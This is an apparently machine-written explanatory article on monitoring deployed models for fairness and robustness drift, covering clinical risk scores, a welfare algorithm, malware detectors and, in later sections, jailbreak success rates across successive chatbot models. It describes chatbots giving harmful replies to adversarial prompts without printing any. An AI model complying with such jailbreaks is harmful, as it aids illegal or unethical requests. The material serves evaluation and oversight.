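# Monitoring deployed AI models for loss of robustness and fairness

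## What a monitor for robustness and fairness has to measure

A monitor is a procedure that runs alongside a machine-learning model in use and repeatedly estimates one property, such as robustness or fairness, to find out whether the model would still pass the tests it passed at launch. The model is a function, fitted to past data by a computer, that turns an input, such as a patient's record, into an output, such as a probability. Fairness in this field usually means that the model works about equally well for different groups of people. Robustness means that it keeps behaving correctly when inputs become unusual or are designed to make it fail. Both can decline after launch because patients and users change, attackers learn, and suppliers update the model.

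A hospital readmission score is a typical case. Before a patient goes home, the model uses the patient's record to estimate the probability of readmission within 30 days. If the estimate passes a threshold, staff arrange home nursing visits, early follow-up or remote monitoring. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical scores, describes two kinds of error. The model can miss a high-risk patient, who then goes home without support, or wrongly flag a patient, who then takes up nursing capacity that others need.

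Robustness is easier to see in a chatbot. Suppose a bank offers its customers an assistant built on a large language model, a program that generates text in reply to a prompt. The bank adds safety filters, which are classifiers that block harmful requests and replies. Some users will write jailbreaks, prompts meant to make the system comply with a request it should refuse.

### Distribution shift

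Distribution shift is a change, after training, in a model's inputs (X) or in how they relate to the true outcome the model is meant to predict (y). Statisticians distinguish three kinds.

- **Covariate shift:** the inputs, P(X), change, while the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y | X), stays the same. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, a review from an expert group at the UK medicines regulator, describe a software update to mammography equipment that altered the images. An AI system for breast screening then recalled three times as many women, although nobody had touched the model.
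- **Label shift:** the outcome rate, P(y), changes, while the inputs typical of each outcome, P(X | y), stay the same. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, give the example of flu, which is common in one season and rare in another.
- **Concept drift:** P(y | X) changes, so that the same record now points to a different outcome. New diagnostic criteria do this. So would a good home-care programme, which lowers the readmission risk of patients whose records look just as they did before.

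Real changes seldom involve only one kind. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that Covid vaccination changed both how common the disease was and how often infection led to death. They also warn that any of the three kinds of change can lower accuracy, so a fall in accuracy does not show which one caused it.

A case from Vanderbilt University Medical Center shows how easy such a fall is to misread. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) tracked the number needed to screen for a score that predicts suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. This is the number of patients the score flags for each true case. Its monthly median was 19 in the first year, but it jumped to 136 in February 2021, after the hospital had begun applying the score to a much broader population. Among the original patients, it was still only 22. A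 monitor that tracked only the hospital-wide figure would have suggested that the model was broken.

### Fairness gaps

Group fairness means that a chosen statistic is similar across groups, and the fairness gap is the difference in that statistic between two groups. Group fairness is the usual approach in medicine. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review, covers 35 studies, all of which used group measures. None measured fairness between individuals.

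Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 in group A and 100 in group B return to hospital within 30 days. In group A, the score correctly flags 140 of the 200 who return and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 who don't. In group B, it correctly flags 60 of the 100 who return and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 who don't. Ŷ = 1 means that the score flags a patient, and Y = 1 means that the patient returns. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) formally defines demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds; calibration has an older history in psychological testing.

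- **Demographic parity** compares P(Ŷ = 1), the share of each group that the score flags. That is 22% in group A and 10.5% in group B, a gap of 11.5 percentage points.
- **Equal opportunity** compares P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), the true positive rate: of the patients who do return, how many did the score catch? It caught 70% in group A and 60% in group B, a gap of 10 points.
- **Equalised odds** adds P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), the false positive rate, which is 10% in group A and 5% in group B. Roy and colleagues take the larger of the two differences as the gap, here 10 points.
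- **Calibration within groups** compares P(Y = 1 | score = s), the share who return among patients with the same score. If 30% of group A patients with a score of 0.3 come back but only 24% of such patients in group B do, the gap at that score is 6 points.

Which gap to monitor depends on how staff use the score. Roy and colleagues prioritize missed cases for readmission and sepsis alerts, because a patient who is missed doesn't get needed help. False positives matter more for a score that predicts death in intensive care than for other scores, because one may prompt a premature conversation about ending treatment.

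A hospital cannot simply demand that every gap be zero. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives an equation that ties the false positive rate (FPR) to the outcome rate p, the true positive rate (TPR) and the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who turn out to be true cases:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If the hospital retunes the score until PPV and TPR are both 60% in both groups, the false positive rate is 10% in Group A, where p = 20%, and 4.4% in Group B, where p = 10%. Retuning can equalize these rates only by making PPV or TPR differ between the groups, unless the score produces no false positives or detects no true cases.

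Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that are probabilities. Their three conditions are calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups among people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups among people who do not. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same outcome rate, and an approximate version of the theorem applies when the conditions hold only roughly. When outcome rates differ, even perfect prediction violates demographic parity. A perfect readmission score, for example, would flag 20% of group A and 10% of group B.

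This was the central issue in the dispute over COMPAS, a score of US defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica objected that the score's error rates differed between black and white defendants. The vendor replied that defendants labelled high-risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups. Chouldechova found both observations correct. In the Florida data that ProPublica published, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the score could not have both equal predictive value and equal error rates.

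A shift in outcome rates can change one fairness gap and leave another the same, so the choice of statistic determines which changes a monitor will miss. If group B's readmission rate doubles to 20% through pure label shift, the group's true and false positive rates stay the same, and a monitor on equalised odds detects no change. But the group's positive predictive value rises from 60% to 77%, and the score now understates its patients' risk.

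### Adversarial accuracy and attack success rate

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model fail. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that any measurement begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. For images, the usual rule is that the attacker may change the picture only by a small amount ε. For the bank's filter, a sensible rule is that a reworded prompt must still make the same harmful request, much as disguised malware must still run.

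Adversarial accuracy, which many papers call robust accuracy, is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write it as a function of ε:

adversarial accuracy(ε) = (number of test inputs with d > ε) / (number of test inputs)

Here d is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify that input, and it is zero if the model was wrong to begin with. Attack success rate is the share of inputs the model first classified correctly that it gets wrong after an attack. Suppose a filter blocks 900 of 1,000 harmful requests as first written, and 600 after attackers reword them. Its adversarial accuracy is 60%. Of the 900 requests it first blocked, 300 now get through, so the attack success rate is 33%. If the filter had blocked all 1,000 at the start, the two measures would add up to one,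 as *RobustBlack* (2024) notes.

Nobody can try every permitted change, so testers run the best attacks they have and count the inputs the model still gets right. This gives an upper bound on the true figure because, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes, someone may yet discover a stronger attack. Scionis and colleagues stress that a high score alone does not show whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak. The choice of ε also matters. When they varied it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, all ten models they compared moved at least two places in the ranking. A monitored robustness score may therefore fall because the attacks have improved, even if the model has not changed.

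A chatbot's free-text reply has no correct label to compare against. Instead, a judge, who may be a person or another model, decides whether each reply fulfils the harmful request, and the attack success rate is the share of cases judged successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rate depends heavily on how tries are counted. Some studies give the attacker one try per request, and others count a success if any of several hundred tries works. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

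Errors by the judge distort the figure too. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR and FPR now belong to the judge. In one of their examples two systems share a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%. Put the same chatbot before and after an update in place of the two systems, and a monitor would register a change in safety that never happened. The attacks, the number of tries and the judge all have to stay fixed, or be re-measured, for a trend to mean anything.

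### Why ordinary accuracy monitoring misses both

Software teams have long tracked response times, outages and error rates, and many machine-learning teams also track overall accuracy. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) note that a system can stay available and return valid responses while its fairness or safety deteriorates.

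Suppose group B makes up 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients and, after a change in record-keeping, the score correctly predicts 30 of the group's readmissions instead of 60. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points, which is easily mistaken for noise, but the equal opportunity gap grows from 10 percentage points to 40.

To measure that gap, the hospital must know each patient's group and outcome. The outcome takes 30 days to arrive, and the hospital never learns it if the patient returns to a different hospital. Demographic parity requires only group membership, so it is the quickest of the four to monitor, but Hardt and colleagues object that a model can satisfy it by choosing well in one group and poorly in the other.

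The recorded outcome may be misleading. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes a US algorithm that used health costs as a proxy for health needs and so rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. A monitor that compared the algorithm's predictions with recorded costs would have made the same mistake.

Accuracy monitoring misses losses of robustness for a different reason, which is that the inputs that would reveal them may not have arrived yet. Last month's traffic contains, at best, last month's attacks. Sampling more ordinary inputs hardly helps. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure. Attackers search for failures deliberately, so defenders have to do the same or look in live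 inputs for signs that an attacker is searching.

### From a one-time audit to a monitor

An audit measures a property once, on a fixed dataset. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, treat fairness as something that unfolds while a system runs. Their monitor uses the outcomes so far to compute an interval that contains the true value with high confidence. They distinguish between confidence in the interval at each moment and confidence in all the intervals together. If a hospital computes a 95% interval from fresh, independent data every day for 30 days, there is about a 79% chance that at least one interval misses the true value. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals built so that, with high confidence, they are all correct.

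However, repeating a poor measurement does not make it better. According to Roy and colleagues, a clean audit may mean that there is no disparity, that the diagnostic looked at the wrong features, or that the group was too small for the test to detect anything. The result looks the same in each case, even if a monitor repeats the audit every week.

A monitor can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, or respond too slowly to a real change. The average run length is the average time until a false alarm. The false alarm rate is its reciprocal, as *E-detectors* (2022) explains, so a weekly check with an average run length of 100 weeks has a false alarm rate of 1% per week. Detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm. Researchers usually average it over the runs in which no false alarm came first, as *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*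 (2026) does.

Shortening the detection delay generally causes more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the theory, illustrates this with a rule that takes 60 samples to detect a change. An attempt to speed it up sets off a false alarm at sample 112. A 60-sample delay lasts one second for a sensor that takes 60 readings a second, but two months for a clinic that takes one a day. For a fairness monitor, the delay can also be measured by the number of patients in the affected group whom the score misses before the alarm.

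Measurement is the first step in monitoring. The hospital chooses a statistic, a baseline and a tolerable range, and estimates the gap as outcomes come in. It then uses a statistical test to check whether the gap has widened more than chance would explain. If so, an alarm goes to someone with the authority to act, who has to work out whether the patients changed, a data feed broke or the model really serves one group worse. After that, the hospital can choose a response, such as repairing the data, retraining the model, returning to an earlier version or restricting its use. The steps are the same for the chatbot, with attacks in place of outcomes. Naveed and colleagues find that existing tools largely automate observation and detection, while people still do much of the configuring, investigating and responding. Of the 78 sources in their review that present a monitoring approach or tool,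 nine evaluate it in live production.

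## How fairness and robustness change after deployment

A deployed model can get worse without being changed, because its inputs or the correct answers to them change. It can also get worse when someone updates it, as when a hospital retrains its readmission score or a supplier updates the language model behind a bank's chatbot. Evidence about one kind of decline is of little use for predicting the other. An unchanged model gives the same answers to the same inputs, apart from random variation in a chatbot's wording, so its decline appears only on new cases. An updated model may also fail on inputs that the previous version handled well.

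### How a gap opens in a fixed model

Suppose a hospital has two groups of patients. In each group, 80% of cases are easy and 20% are hard. The score is correct for 95% of the easy cases and 70% of the hard ones. Its accuracy in both groups is therefore 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the accuracy gap is zero.

One of the groups makes up a tenth of the traffic. The share of hard cases in that group then rises to half, perhaps because a clinic for complicated patients has joined the hospital. The group's accuracy falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%, which opens a gap of 7.5 percentage points with the rest of the traffic. Overall accuracy falls only 0.75 points, from 90% to 89.25%. The score is still as accurate on easy cases and on hard cases as it was at launch.

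The gap opened because the group's accuracy fell by 7.5 points. Its share of hard cases rose by 30 points, and the score is 25 points less accurate on hard cases than on easy ones (0.30 × 25 = 7.5). Overall accuracy fell by only a tenth of that, because the group makes up a tenth of the cases. If both groups had changed in the same way, overall accuracy would have fallen by the full 7.5 points and the gap would have stayed at zero. If the score had been equally accurate on easy and hard cases, the group would have lost no accuracy. Auditors who find no gap at launch therefore learn little about whether one can open later, unless they also check how much accuracy varies within each group.

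That example is covariate shift confined to one group. Label shift confined to one group works differently. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that when outcome rates change within groups, some fairness criteria carry over exactly from launch, while others can drift even though the classifier is fixed. Equalised odds carries over, as the earlier example of group B's doubled readmission rate showed. Demographic parity can drift, because it compares the share of each group that the score flags, which is

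TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

and this moves whenever the outcome rate p moves. In that example, group B has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%, so when its readmission rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the flagged share rises from 10.5% to 16%. Group A's share is still 22%, so the demographic parity gap shrinks from 11.5 points to 6. A monitor on that gap would register an improvement, although the score still misses 40% of the group B patients who return.

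The link between group membership and other inputs can change too. In *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, Motta, Li and colleagues demonstrate this with a synthetic dataset of 2,000 loan applicants. At first, income alone determined who should get a loan, and income was unrelated to age. A simple model learned this rule perfectly and approved 58% of test applicants aged 40 or over and 52% of younger ones. The researchers then made older applicants poorer on average and changed the correct decisions so that age counted against an applicant. The same model's accuracy fell to 91.5%, and it approved 36% of the older group and 72% of the younger.

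These two changes caused separate problems. The model gave age almost no weight (0.011, against 9.347 for income), so the new difference in approvals came from the new link between age and income. Accuracy fell because the correct answers had changed and no longer depended on income alone.

Motta and colleagues then retrained the model on the new data. A version tuned for accuracy got every case right and approved 25% of older applicants and 79% of younger ones, a wider gap than before. A version tuned for equal approval rates approved 45% of older applicants and 44% of younger ones, but its accuracy was only 72%. They conclude that retraining for accuracy alone may amplify bias. This is true of demographic parity, the measure they used. Under equal opportunity, the perfectly accurate model has no gap, because it approves everyone who qualifies in both groups. Monitoring data cannot show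 whether that retraining did harm, because the answer depends on whether age should count in the decision.

The population a model serves also changes when its owner deploys it in a new place. *Maintaining fairness across distribution shift* (Schrouff, 2022) describes a model that recognises skin conditions from photographs, developed with data from a US teledermatology service. On data from that service, its performance differed by about 1% at most between age groups. When Schrouff's team tested it on data from skin cancer clinics in Australia and a teledermatology service in Colombia, the gap grew to between 16% and 21%. The model still performed well for young patients, but its performance got worse with age. The patients, the mix of conditions and the photography had all changed, so no single kind of shift explained the gap.

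### Why an old model becomes easier to attack

Robustness can decline even if attackers keep using the same methods. Adversarial accuracy counts the inputs for which the smallest successful change, d, is larger than the attacker's budget ε. If new inputs lie closer to the boundary between the model's two answers, d is smaller and the same attack succeeds more often.

Suppose a malware detector classifies 950 of 1,000 apps correctly, and a given attack can cause it to misclassify 150 of those, so its adversarial accuracy is 80%. Two years later, it classifies 930 of 1,000 new apps correctly, but the same attack can flip 330 of those. Adversarial accuracy has dropped to 60%, while ordinary accuracy has fallen only two points. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of Android malware detectors, proposes this mechanism as a plausible explanation of its results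 but does not test it directly.

Attackers also adapt. Malware writers disguise their code or write programs that alter themselves, which changes the detector's input but keeps the harmful function. This also causes distribution shift, but the shift is deliberately aimed at the model's weak points. In a dataset of real malware collected over many years, natural and deliberate changes are hard to tell apart.

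### Ten years of surgical risk scores

The fullest evidence on fairness drift, the change in a fairness gap after deployment, comes from surgery. Doctors already knew that clinical models decay. In the early months of the Covid pandemic, for instance, a sepsis model issued 43% more alerts, and its users temporarily switched it off. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such decay affects some patients more than others, using records of 1,739,666 operations on about a million patients at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals.

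Davis and colleagues trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. Each is a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The inputs are based on those of a risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons and exclude race and ethnicity. They measured the models' performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with White patients and women with men.

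One copy of each model stayed frozen. A second copy received the kind of maintenance hospitals already use, based on all patients together. An algorithm tracked calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, and raised an alarm when it got worse. A statistical test then selected the mildest adequate option: keep the model, shift every probability up or down, rescale the probabilities, or adjust them along a flexible curve. The forests themselves did not change. Over the decade, the mortality model had two updates, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. Four of the twelve updates came in 2020.

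All three frozen models lost accuracy and calibration overall. What happened to the gaps varied a good deal.

| Gap | Frozen model | Effect of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission: accuracy, Black and White patients | Stable | None |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, Black and White patients | Widened | Both groups improved, gap remained |
| Readmission: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to near its starting size |
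| Mortality: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Grew less, but did not return to its starting size |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, women and men | Widened | No detectable effect on the trend |
| Pneumonia: calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stayed stable, and so larger than in the frozen model |

The readmission model declined most overall, but its racial gaps held steady because its accuracy fell by similar amounts for Black and White patients. The pneumonia model behaved like the worked example. Its accuracy and specificity (the share of patients without pneumonia whom the model correctly leaves unflagged) fell for both races, but fell further for Black patients. The updates helped both groups but did not close the new gap, which is unsurprising because they applied one correction to everybody. Such a correction can fix an error that all patients share, but it cannot change the probabilities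 for one group without also changing identical probabilities for patients in another.

In the last row of the table, the gap between men and women narrowed because the frozen pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men and stayed the same for women. Updating the model improved calibration mainly for men, which brought the gap back. Davis and colleagues think this is likely because men account for 1.58 million of the operations and women for 159,000, so an update fitted to everyone mostly fits men. Few people would want to undo the update because it worsened the fairness metric, since no group's calibration suffered.

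The accuracy gaps between women and men can also mislead. A hospital that tracked only these gaps would have concluded that the models served women better. In 2013, accuracy was between 9 and 12.5 points higher for women, so a widening gap means that men fell further behind. But complications were rarer among women, and a model can be accurate on a rare outcome by flagging few people. Among patients who returned to hospital, the share that the readmission model had caught was 14 percentage points lower for women than for men. The share of pneumonia cases that the pneumonia model had caught was 18 points lower for women.

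Updating the readmission model had a drawback even for the population as a whole. Without updates, the model identified a growing share of the patients who returned. Updating restored its accuracy and calibration but pushed that share below its starting level. Updating could therefore be the wrong choice for a hospital that arranges home visits based on the score.

Davis and colleagues call the work exploratory. They tested many trends without formally correcting for multiple comparisons, though they used a stricter significance threshold of 0.01 to compensate. They could not follow patients who were neither Black nor White because the quarterly numbers were too small. The patients were veterans, who are mostly men. The study also did not test an update that takes groups into account. The result for monitoring is still fairly robust. The same maintenance procedure closed one gap, left others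 unchanged and enlarged another, so a hospital cannot assume that keeping a model calibrated will keep it fair.

In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the equal opportunity gap by race ranged from about 1 to 8 percentage points across test years. It changed most in 2020–2021, when employment variables gained influence. Recalibrating by group cut the demographic parity gap by an average of 2.6 points without changing how well the model ranked borrowers. The recession behind those changes was simulated, so the results are better evidence for the method than for what happened to real borrowers.

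### Retraining on new patients

Recalibration changes a model only slightly. Full retraining can change which patients the model flags, and developers must also decide how much old data to keep. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) examined this in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, using glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, most of them children. Their model identifies high-risk weeks, those with more than three episodes in which blood glucose stays above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours.

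They divided each of four datasets into six batches by date and compared four policies:

- keep the first model;
- retrain on all past batches;
- retrain on a random sample of past data about as large as one batch;
- retrain on the latest batch alone.

Each model was tested on the next batch and, separately, on a fixed set of patients held back from training. Retraining on all past data or on the random sample ranked weeks best, with an average AUC of 0.64 to 0.65. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a high-risk week above a low-risk one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC for the other two policies was 0.59 to 0.62, so none of the models ranked weeks very well.

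In the averages reported by Bilionis and colleagues, retraining on all past data gave a smaller equal opportunity gap than never retraining for all four attributes tested (sex, age, household income and the education of the child's caregiver). They also write that training on the latest batch alone consistently enlarged the differences between groups, but their averages only partly support this. For age, that policy produced the largest gap, 17 percentage points, compared with 12 when retraining on all past data and 16 with no retraining. For sex, it produced the smallest gap, 13 points, compared with 16 when retraining on all past data and 21 with no retraining. For caregiver education, never retraining produced the largest gap, 25 points.

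The datasets contain only 99 to 181 participants each, so a batch holds roughly 17 to 30 people, and the true positive rate for one sex within a batch may depend on a handful of them. Differences of a few percentage points between policies could easily be due to chance.

The study also measured how often an update reverses the prediction for the same case, which a fairness gap does not show. Between consecutive retrainings, up to 7% of predictions flipped. Unstable predictions affected 5.4% of participants from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. They also affected 4.2% of older participants and 1.3% of younger ones. Overall accuracy can stay level because some flips correct errors while others introduce them, but a flip still changes the service for a family that plans its week around the warning.

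### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Unlike the surgical and diabetes studies, which replayed old records, Amsterdam tried to correct a model for bias and then used it on people. From 2021 the city developed Smart Check to select welfare applications for closer review for possible fraud or error. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model was trained on past cases, used 15 pieces of information about an application and passed its selections to a member of staff to check. Before piloting the model, the city analysed it for bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality.

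This was already more than other governments had done. Rotterdam admitted to Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that the city revised its welfare model after tests revealed bias, but that some biases, including one against women, were present in the live pilot. The city then scrapped the system. In *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, the technology speaker Mark reports that the model had initially singled out migrants and men, and that developers had reweighted the training data to correct this. If so, the bias by sex reversed direction after the correction. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*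 (Guo and Geiger, 2025), published by MIT Technology Review, reports that the system was neither fair nor effective in the pilot. It draws on an investigation for which the city disclosed several versions of the model and data on real applications.

The published accounts do not establish why the correction failed. Reweighting balances a model's errors on the cases in the file, but new applicants may differ from those cases, or the file may have been too small to show what the weights would do. Schrouff and her team found a similar failure with a model that predicts long stays in intensive care. They corrected the model until it met common fairness criteria in general units, but in specialist cardiac units the correction made fairness slightly worse.

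Amsterdam's problem appeared as soon as the model began processing live applications, so it was not gradual drift. This matters for monitoring because it shows that a fairness gap measured on historical data is a poor baseline for a live monitor, which needs a new one measured from the first weeks of use.

### Malware detectors from 2008 to 2020

For robustness, the longest record comes from *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift*. It draws on a public collection of Android apps, harmless and malicious, sorted by year from 2008 to 2020. About 78,000 records come from real phones and 64,000 from an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. For each app, the dataset has static features, mostly the permissions it requests, and dynamic features, which count the calls it makes to the operating system while running. The researchers trained seven types of classifier on these and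 evaluated them under three protocols:

- **Same-year:** train and test on apps from one year, which gives a baseline.
- **Cross-year:** train on one year and test on later years without any update.
- **Expanding-window:** retrain on all data up to a given year and test on later ones.

Two other versions of retraining served as controls. One used a sample from all past years, about as large as a single year's data, to test whether any benefit came merely from having more examples. The other used only the latest three years.

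The attacks changed an app's list of features. For each training set, the researchers fitted a simple stand-in model, found feature changes that would fool it, and tried the same changes on the seven real targets. One attack, FGSM, takes a single step in the direction that most increases the stand-in's error. The other, SPSA, estimates a direction by trying random changes. Validity rules then rounded the results, since an app either requests a permission or doesn't, and makes a whole number of system calls.

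Under cross-year testing with FGSM, the loss in adversarial accuracy compared with the same-year baseline grew with the number of years between training and test data. The rank correlation between the loss and the number of years was 0.56 for dynamic features and 0.69 for static features on real phones, and 0.68 and 0.76 on the emulator. A correlation of 1 would mean that each additional year brought a larger loss. The average loss was between 10 and 18 percentage points.

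For the dynamic features, adversarial accuracy fell mostly because the detectors became worse at recognising newer apps, not because they became easier to attack. Adversarial accuracy counts every wrong answer, whatever the cause. FGSM flipped only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers on these features, and on the emulator average accuracy was 74.3% without an attack and 72.8% with one. The static features give better evidence that older models become easier to attack. On the emulator, the attack cut average accuracy from 80.7% to 49.8%, and in several configurations adversarial accuracy declined faster over the years than ordinary accuracy did, especially for models trained on the earliest data. Anyone who monitors adversarial accuracy should therefore plot ordinary accuracy next to it.

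Retraining produced a split result as well. The figures are average adversarial accuracy under FGSM.

| Data | No retraining | All past years | Sample of past years | Latest three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, emulator | 49.8% | 56.3% | 53.9% | 50.8% |
| Static, real phones | 59.6% | 61.5% | 64.2% | 53.0% |
| Dynamic, emulator | 72.8% | 57.2% | 49.1% | 60.4% |
| Dynamic, real phones | 77.3% | 66.6% | 62.6% | 67.5% |

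The paper's abstract states that expanding-window retraining reduces the loss of robustness without eliminating it, which matches the results for static features. With dynamic features, every form of retraining did worse than not retraining, by 9.8 to 14.7 points on real phones. The paper suggests that old examples may dilute what a model learns about recent apps. That would explain why, with dynamic features, training on the latest three years did better than training on the full history, but not why a model trained on a single year did better than both. The latest data is not always the best choice either, since it gave the lowest score with static features on real phones.

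The study is also limited because its attackers never saw or queried the models they were attacking, and a determined attacker would do better. They also edited lists of feature values rather than actual apps, so nobody knows whether an app with those features would install, run and still do its harm. SPSA had a success rate of zero because the validity rules erased all of its changes to static features and 97% of its changes to dynamic features on the emulator. A team that saw only the success rate might have taken this for excellent robustness. Checking how much of an attack survives the rules takes little effort and prevents that mistake.

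### From one release to the next

Developers replace chatbot models more often than they leave them to become outdated. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared four models that accept both text and images with their successors. Every model received the same 726 adversarial prompts, written by 26 experienced testers, which asked for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half the prompts used an image, and each of those had a text-only equivalent. Human raters scored the replies for harm on a five-point scale, giving 82,256 ratings in total.

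| Older and newer model | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B → Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

These attack success rates come from the study's appendix. The main text gives lower rates for some of the older models, such as 4% to 7% for GPT-4o, but the changes that Ford and colleagues report between generations match the appendix. In both sets of figures, the newer GPT and Claude models produced harmful replies more often than the older ones. They also refused less often. A model that refuses nearly every request scores very well on such a test, so part of the increase may be a side effect of a deliberate effort to make the models more helpful.

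A bigger worry is that different panels rated the older and newer models, with seventeen people on the first and twelve on the second. If the second panel was stricter, safety could appear to decline when it hadn't. Ford and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for strict and lenient raters, and it still estimated higher harm for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. But its estimates were about four times less precise for the newer models than for the older ones, and the fitting procedure did not fully converge. Having the second panel re-rate some of the old replies would have been a more direct check.

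In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They applied 11 published jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions and tested the resulting prompts on four Llama and eight GPT models. Attack success generally fell from older models to newer ones, most clearly within a family. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply showed an understanding of the harmful request and answered it completely. The automatic judge they used for this comparison was right on 95% of 330 hand-labelled replies. Eight earlier judging methods scored between 29% and 81% on the same kind of replies, which is another reason to keep the judge fixed.

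The two results conflict less than they seem to. *JailMeter* covers only text, and on text-only prompts Ford and colleagues also found a small improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The increase for GPT came from prompts with images. The Claude models did get worse on text, but Huang and colleagues did not test them. The studies also define a successful attack differently. Ford and colleagues can count a mildly harmful reply as a success, while *JailMeter* counts an incomplete one as a failure. Published jailbreaks may also make new models look more robust than they are, because developers have had time to train against them. It is reasonable to believe that newer models resist well-known text attacks better and that a particular upgrade can still open a weakness elsewhere. A study of successive generations of Google's Gemma models, covered under repeated adversarial testing, makes a similar comparison.

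Both studies compare different models, so they concern what happens when a supplier swaps one model for another, not whether a deployed chatbot deteriorates over time. To the bank, a swap can look just like drift, because the assistant keeps the same name and screen but one week begins to answer requests it used to refuse. A fixed set of prompts helps to distinguish the two. If the success rate on those prompts jumps while the judge and the bank's own filters and instructions stay the same, the model behind the assistant has probably changed. If the rate holds steady while harmful replies to real customers increase, the customers or the attackers have changed, and the old prompts no longer represent what they send.

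## Testing a stream of decisions for a widening fairness gap

Suppose the hospital knows every patient's group and outcome, so it can compute the fairness gap each week. (The next section covers missing information and remedies such as prediction-powered monitoring, which uses model predictions in place of some missing outcomes.) The weekly figure will vary even if nothing has changed. Say the score catches 70% of the patients who return in group A and 68% in group B, and 50 patients from each group return every week. The true equal opportunity gap is 2 percentage points, but the weekly estimate has a standard deviation of about 9 points, so a gap of 10 points or more will occur by chance in about one week in five. A monitor has to distinguish such weeks from a lasting change.

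### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the hospital runs it once. If the hospital runs an independent test on each week's new patients, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%, and the average is 2.6 false alarms a year.

Testing all the data collected so far, rather than each week's data separately, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated up to 1,000 tosses of a biased coin and computed a standard lower bound on its chance of heads, set to be wrong 10% of the time. When they computed the bound once, at any sample size, it was wrong about that often. When they recomputed it as tosses came in, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10%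 of runs.

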